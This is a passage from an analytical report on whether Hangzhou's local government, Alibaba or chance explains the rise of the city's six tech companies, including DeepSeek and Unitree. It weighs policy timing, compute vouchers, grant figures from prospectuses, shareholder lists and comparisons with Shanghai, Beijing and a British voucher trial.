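The founders barely knew one another. Zhu Mingming invited all six to dinner in the spring of 2025 and told the New York Times that they had never all met in person before. This counts against the idea that the companies formed a close community whose leaders learned from each other, but they could still be connected more loosely, since companies can hire from the same pool of engineers without their founders meeting.

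DeepSeek poses a bigger problem. If most of its important work happens in Beijing, then Beijing's engineers and universities deserve part of the credit that Hangzhou receives, and the group would lose the member that did most to make it famous abroad.

Robotics is the best evidence against the sceptic's view. Two of the six companies make four-legged robots, and *“六小龙”横空出世一年半 杭州悄悄布下了哪些棋？* (童 and 沈, 2026) counts more than 700 robot-related companies in Hangzhou. It puts the city's share of the Chinese market at 80 percent for robot dogs and 50 percent for humanoids. These figures describe an industry that exists regardless of the nickname, but they do little to explain why a games studio and a language-model company are in the same city.

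Early in 2026 Zhejiang named 96 "new little dragons" in technology, more than half of them in Hangzhou, according to 澎湃新闻's *杭州何止“六小龙”* (2026). Companies had to meet a minimum level of research spending and be between 3 and 10 years old, which would have excluded DeepSeek, then two and a half. This group could provide a fairer test because the province chose the companies before most became famous, so researchers could follow the failures as well as the successes.

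### How other cities and investors reacted

Officials elsewhere in China largely assumed that Hangzhou had done something they could copy. In Jiangsu, a wealthy neighbouring province, the state-backed *Xinhua Daily* ran several articles asking why DeepSeek and the others had emerged in Hangzhou instead. Media in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, asked what their city could learn. On 5 February 2025 Guangdong's party secretary named three technology companies in a New Year speech, and two of them, DeepSeek and Unitree, were from Hangzhou. Sixth Tone links this anxiety to China's system for promoting local officials, which is based partly on economic growth and makes provinces compete.

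Many officials came to see the companies. That February, Deep Robotics was receiving seven or eight groups a day, about a hundred people, and a manager told 重庆商报 (2025) that the visitors had worn out the automatic door. 澎湃新闻 reported that by May a Hangzhou exhibition hall had a room for the six companies, and that three provincial delegations had visited since March. The visits show how widely officials believed in a Hangzhou method, but they aren't independent evidence that one existed, since officials on study trips need to return with a policy and can't reproduce Alibaba's presence in the city.

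Several Hangzhou founders told the New York Times anonymously that government support had made it harder to raise money from foreign venture capital firms. They feared ending up like ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, whose executives have faced questions in the US Congress about its ties to the Chinese state. As they saw it, a company could either take government money and build for the Chinese market, or raise enough privately to open an office somewhere like Singapore and approach foreign investors from there, though only government money was realistic for most.

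State support is probably only one reason foreign investors stayed away. US rules that took effect in January 2025 also restrict American investment in some Chinese AI companies. But if the founders are even partly right, public money sometimes replaces foreign money instead of adding to it, and the companies gained less extra capital than a list of public investments would suggest.

### Where the explanations disagree

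The disagreement is over three points, one of which is whether support came early enough. Public investment can explain a company's survival only if the money arrived while the company still needed it, whereas a university or large employer could have shaped the founders and staff years earlier.

The explanations also differ on whether the support was large enough to matter. Free rent or a modest investment could keep a small games studio or robot maker going, but would matter much less to a company backed by a hedge fund. People who emphasize good service from officials can accept that the sums were small, as long as officials solved a problem the company could not solve alone.

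Finally, the explanations differ on whether Hangzhou did anything that other cities did not. If Nanjing or Shenzhen offered similar subsidies and service, those policies cannot explain why these companies were in Hangzhou. Alibaba would then be the clearest difference between Hangzhou and the other cities, and chance would be harder to dismiss.

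## What dates, company accounts and other cities show

Dates can rule out some of the credit that Hangzhou's government receives, because a policy cannot explain an earlier success. But a policy that came early enough may still have had no effect.

### Which policies came early enough

| Company | Breakthrough | Earlier local support linked to the company | City compute vouchers at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
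| Manycore | Kujiale went on sale, 2013 | None identified | Ten years away |
| Game Science | First *Black Myth: Wukong* trailer, August 2020; release, August 2024 | Xihu district's rent relief | None at the trailer; available by the release |
| Unitree | First humanoid robot, August 2023; Spring Festival gala, January 2025 | Project Eagle, by one radio report | First year of the scheme, then a larger budget |
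| BrainCo | An athlete wearing its bionic hand lit the flame at Hangzhou's Asian Para Games, October 2023 | The city's invitation to move, 2018 | First year of the scheme |
| Deep Robotics | Revenue doubled in 2024 and tripled in 2025 | A state innovation fund's investment, by Sheng's account | Available |
| DeepSeek | R1 released, January 2025 | None identified | Available, with a larger budget from 2024 |

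Which event counts as a company's breakthrough is partly a matter of judgement. Manycore's could be dated as late as 2024, when it led the Chinese market for spatial-design software with a 23.2 percent share, according to research the company paid for. But it already had revenue of 664 million yuan in 2023, so its business was well established when the vouchers began.

The June 2025 AI plan, Xihu's own vouchers, the robot regulation and the Runmiao fund all came too late to explain the rise of any of the six companies. The first city vouchers are harder to rule out, because DeepSeek and Unitree could in principle have claimed them before the events that made them famous. How much they could have helped those two companies depends on how much a voucher could have been worth.

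Project Eagle began in 2010, before any of the six companies existed. Its timing therefore fits even the companies with no known connection to it, so an early date is weak evidence that it helped a company unless there was also a payment.

Unitree earned about 56 percent of its main business revenue outside mainland China in both 2023 and 2024, so local demand does not explain its early growth either. Its sales within China then rose from 172 million to 944 million yuan in 2025. Unitree seems to have gained much of its Chinese market through fame, since it attributes the rise partly to its gala performance and partly to China's growing robot industry and policy support for that industry.

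### Grants and tax relief

In its prospectus, Unitree (宇树科技) reported the following amounts.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 159.1 | 392.8 | 1,699.3 |
| Research and development | 50.0 | 70.0 | 145.0 |
| Government grants | 6.6 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Grants as a share of revenue | 4.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Grants as a share of research spending | 13.2% | 14.0% | 12.2% |
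| Tax refunds on software sales | 2.3 | 6.0 | 10.7 |

The grants helped Unitree, which lost 21.4 million yuan before tax in 2023 and would have lost about 28 million without them. A subsidy equal to an eighth of the research budget could also pay for several engineers. But the company's cash and short-term investments grew from 222 million to 1,054 million yuan during 2024, mainly through share sales and its own business operations, and grants of 9.8 million contributed little to that increase.

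These figures combine all grants into one total, so city money can't be separated from national money. Some of the grants may come from outside Zhejiang, since Unitree has subsidiaries in Shenzhen, Shanghai, Beijing and Chongqing. The tax refunds come from a national policy on software, so a company in another city could get them too.

In 2023 and 2024, just before Unitree became famous, it received about twice as much in grants and refunds as it paid in value-added and corporate income tax. Counting only these items, the company received about 12.6 million yuan more from government than it paid over the two years. In 2025 it paid about 92 million yuan in those taxes and received 28 million in grants and refunds.

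The accounts also limit how much compute vouchers could have contributed. Unitree reported no research spending on rented computing and cloud services in 2023, and only 1.2 million yuan in 2024. Even if all the 2024 spending had qualified for the city's 30 percent rate, the voucher would have been worth less than 370,000 yuan, or 0.1 percent of revenue. This spending rose to 15.2 million yuan in 2025 as the company did more work on large AI models. A voucher could now save Unitree millions of yuan, but those savings can't explain how it reached the gala.

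In its prospectus, Manycore reported "other income" of 35.7 million yuan in 2023, 27.0 million in 2024 and 28.2 million in 2025. Companies usually record grants under this heading, along with items such as interest, so Manycore's grants were probably smaller than these totals. Other income equalled 5.4, 3.6 and 3.4 percent of revenue in those years, and between 8 and 10 percent of research spending.

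Manycore also had large losses to cover. Excluding share-based pay and an accounting charge on investors' shares, it lost 242 million yuan in 2023 and 70 million in 2024, then made a profit of 57 million in 2025. By then it had sold preferred shares in many funding rounds. If all of its other income in 2023 had been grants, they would have covered only about an eighth of that year's shortfall.

Deep Robotics is more likely to have needed help. Unitree's prospectus, which compares the two businesses, puts Deep Robotics' revenue at 50 million yuan in 2023, 103 million in 2024 and 337 million in 2025. Deep Robotics spent 64 percent of its 2023 revenue on research. A grant the size of Unitree's that year would have covered about a fifth of that spending, but the comparison does not include Deep Robotics' grants. BrainCo filed confidentially in Hong Kong in January 2026, so the filing did not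 make its accounts public.

A more basic limit is that the published figures start in 2023, when Unitree was seven years old and Manycore twelve. Either company may have depended on a few million yuan to survive its first years, but later accounts can't show whether it did.

### Who owns the shares

Two of Unitree's shareholders before its listing, Shenzhen's city investment company and its subsidiary, carried the official label for state-owned investors. Together they held 0.67 percent. But many partnerships that contain public money do not carry the label. A Beijing robotics fund held 3.8 percent and had nominated a director who also helps run the Beijing government's investment company. The China Internet Investment Fund, a state-backed national fund, held 2.1 percent.

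The most visible public investors in Unitree therefore came from Shenzhen, Beijing and the national government rather than Hangzhou. This makes it harder to check the claim that a Hangzhou city fund invested in 2017. The funds on the shareholder list that have Hangzhou or Zhejiang in their names registered with the regulator in 2020 or later. If the 2017 investment happened, the city fund has probably sold its shares or holds them through another investor. Hangzhou may also have invested in some of the private funds on the list.

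Private investors owned much more of Unitree. The food-delivery group Meituan and its related funds held 9.6 percent, and the venture capital firm Sequoia China held 7.1 percent. Alibaba bought its 0.45 percent for 60 million yuan in June 2025, almost nine years after Unitree was founded, so it did not fund the company's early years.

State investors became more prominent when Unitree listed. According to the company's notices in 中国证券报 (2026), a securities newspaper, the national social security fund and the investment companies of three state-owned groups in oil, electricity and telecoms bought shares worth about 549 million yuan. That was 9 percent of the offering, which raised about 6.1 billion yuan before costs from 40.4 million new shares at 150.80 yuan each. DeepSeek bought shares worth another 141 million yuan and agreed to hold them for three years. This purchase linked DeepSeek and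 Unitree financially, but it came a year and a half after they became famous.

Manycore's offering was smaller. The company aimed to raise up to HK$1.2 billion, according to RTHK's *Manycore set to be first 'little dragon' to go public* (2026). Nine investors committed US$58 million in advance, including US$3 million each from a company owned by Shandong's provincial government and a Hong Kong subsidiary of a Zhejiang construction group. Again, none of the nine was a Hangzhou city fund.

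### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's computing

DeepSeek has disclosed less about its finances, but its papers and its parent's statements allow a comparison with the vouchers. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, said its first AI computing cluster cost nearly 200 million yuan and its second, built in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan. In a 2024 paper, DeepSeek's engineers said the second cluster had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. They estimated that using a cheaper version of the chip and writing their own software to connect the chips cut costs by about half compared with Nvidia's standard system.

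High-Flyer's two clusters cost as much as 150 years of city vouchers at the cap of 8 million yuan a year, and the company had paid for both before the vouchers existed.

The comparison is less lopsided for a single model. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of US$2 per chip-hour, that would cost US$5.6 million, or about 40 million yuan. The estimate leaves out staff, earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek had rented the same Nvidia chips from a qualifying data centre in Hangzhou, the city would have returned about 8 million yuan at its 20 percent rate, almost exactly the cap.

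DeepSeek apparently did not need the money from Hangzhou's vouchers, though a laboratory without a rich parent company might have. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem. The obstacle he named was the ban on exports of advanced chips to China, which the vouchers could not remove.

### What other cities had

Sheng's point that many cities offer good service without producing a world-class technology company needs a comparison to support it. In *A Tale of Three Cities*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Chen (2026) asks why some Chinese cities move from labour-intensive to knowledge-based industry while others do not. Chen compares Hangzhou with Tianjin, a large port city near Beijing, and Hefei, a formerly poor inland city west of Shanghai.

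The thesis uses process tracing, which means reconstructing how events unfolded and checking whether each step led to the next. Chen used interviews and documents to follow the growth of "strategic emerging industries", an official category for industries that depend heavily on new technology.

The main finding is that local governments matter, but that policies and resources are not enough. Chen argues that "change agency", roughly the will and ability of officials to build new industries, triggers the change. It can start with a city's leaders and spread down through reforms, or spread from innovative companies to officials. Tianjin had resources for innovation but fell behind because its government lacked this agency.

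Hefei seems to be the example of the first route, since Chen says government led the creation of its new industries. Hangzhou fits the second, as its transition began with online shopping. If so, officials learned from companies such as Alibaba and then helped later ones. That would combine two of the rival explanations, because private business would have come first and good government would partly have resulted from it.

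Chen also argues that industrial policy alone cannot explain why regions with similar policies end up differently, and that treating it as the only cause risks getting cause and effect backwards. This applies to Hangzhou's vouchers. The city's 2025 plan shows the risk, because the city wrote it partly around DeepSeek's success.

The thesis is limited as evidence about the six companies because it explains the growth of whole industries, and its main statistical comparison of the three cities ends in 2021, before the vouchers and before DeepSeek existed. With only three cases, it can show how a process might work but cannot measure how much that process contributed. "Agency" is also hard to judge apart from results, since officials in a successful city tend to look more capable than those in a struggling one.

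Unitree's prospectus lists the revenue of its main Chinese rivals, which allows a narrower comparison between robot makers. Three of those rivals, UBTech, Dobot and Leju, are in Shenzhen. The combined revenue of Hangzhou's Unitree and Deep Robotics rose from 15 percent of those three companies' total in 2023 to 74 percent in 2025. Hangzhou's companies grew much faster, but Shenzhen's still had more revenue, so Hangzhou was not the only city where such businesses could succeed. Unitree chose the companies for the comparison, and some of them also sell other kinds of robot.

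### Vouchers in Shanghai and Beijing

Other cities offer vouchers much like Hangzhou's. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for compute vouchers in 2025, compared with Hangzhou's 250 million a year. Shanghai has about twice as many people, so the budgets come to roughly 24 yuan per resident in Shanghai and 20 in Hangzhou.

Yizhuang, a development zone in south-east Beijing, offers 100 million yuan a year to repay 30 percent of companies' computing costs, up to 20 million yuan each. That cap is two and a half times Hangzhou's, so a company training a large model might do better in Yizhuang, though it would have to spend about 67 million yuan to reach the cap. Yizhuang's budget would cover only five companies at the cap, while Hangzhou's would cover about 31 at its lower cap.

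Because the three cities' vouchers are so similar, they cannot by themselves explain why a company is in Hangzhou. They could still increase the amount of AI work done in all three cities, or stop Hangzhou from losing companies to the other two. But if every large city has to offer vouchers to keep its companies, much of the spending may have no net effect on where companies locate.

### Whether vouchers change what companies do

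No independent evaluation of Hangzhou's vouchers seems to be public. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Creative Credits, a trial that the British innovation foundation Nesta began in the Manchester area in 2009. Small and medium-sized companies applied for vouchers worth £4,000 to spend on an innovation project with a creative business, such as a design or video company. They had to add at least £1,000 of their own. Nesta awarded 150 vouchers by lottery, then surveyed both winners and losers.

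The lottery matters because ambitious companies are more likely to apply for a subsidy and would probably grow faster anyway. With random selection, the losing applicants show what the winners would have done without the money.

Winning one of the vouchers made a company at least 84 percent more likely to carry out a project with a creative business it had not worked with before. Six months after the projects ended, the winners also reported more innovation and faster sales growth than the losers. After twelve months, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

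These results suggest that vouchers can lead companies to do projects they would not otherwise have done. They show little evidence of lasting benefits, though with only 150 vouchers the trial could have missed a modest long-term effect. The British vouchers paid up to 80 percent of the cost of a small project and introduced companies to a kind of supplier that many had never used. Hangzhou usually repays a smaller share of a bill the company already expects to pay, so its vouchers probably lead to less additional activity.

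Hangzhou could find out by using a lottery when eligible applications exceed the budget. It would need to follow both winners and losers for at least a year, and record how much computing each bought and what they used it for.

### Growth beyond the six

The city can also cite its roughly 700 robot-related companies. It puts the 2025 output of its embodied-AI industry (robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world) at 106.8 billion yuan.

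These are the city's own figures, and the second depends heavily on what counts as embodied AI. Hangzhou's two best-known robot makers, Unitree and Deep Robotics, had combined revenue of about 2 billion yuan that year, less than 2 percent of the total. Output and revenue are different measures, but the gap is so large that most of the industry must consist of less famous companies or businesses that few people would call robot makers.

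The total also doesn't show what caused the growth. Demand for robots was rising across China in 2025, and publicity around the six companies may have attracted customers and investors to other companies in the city. That year was also unusually good. In the first quarter of 2026, Unitree's revenue growth slowed to 68 percent and its profit, excluding one-off items, fell by more than half from a year earlier.
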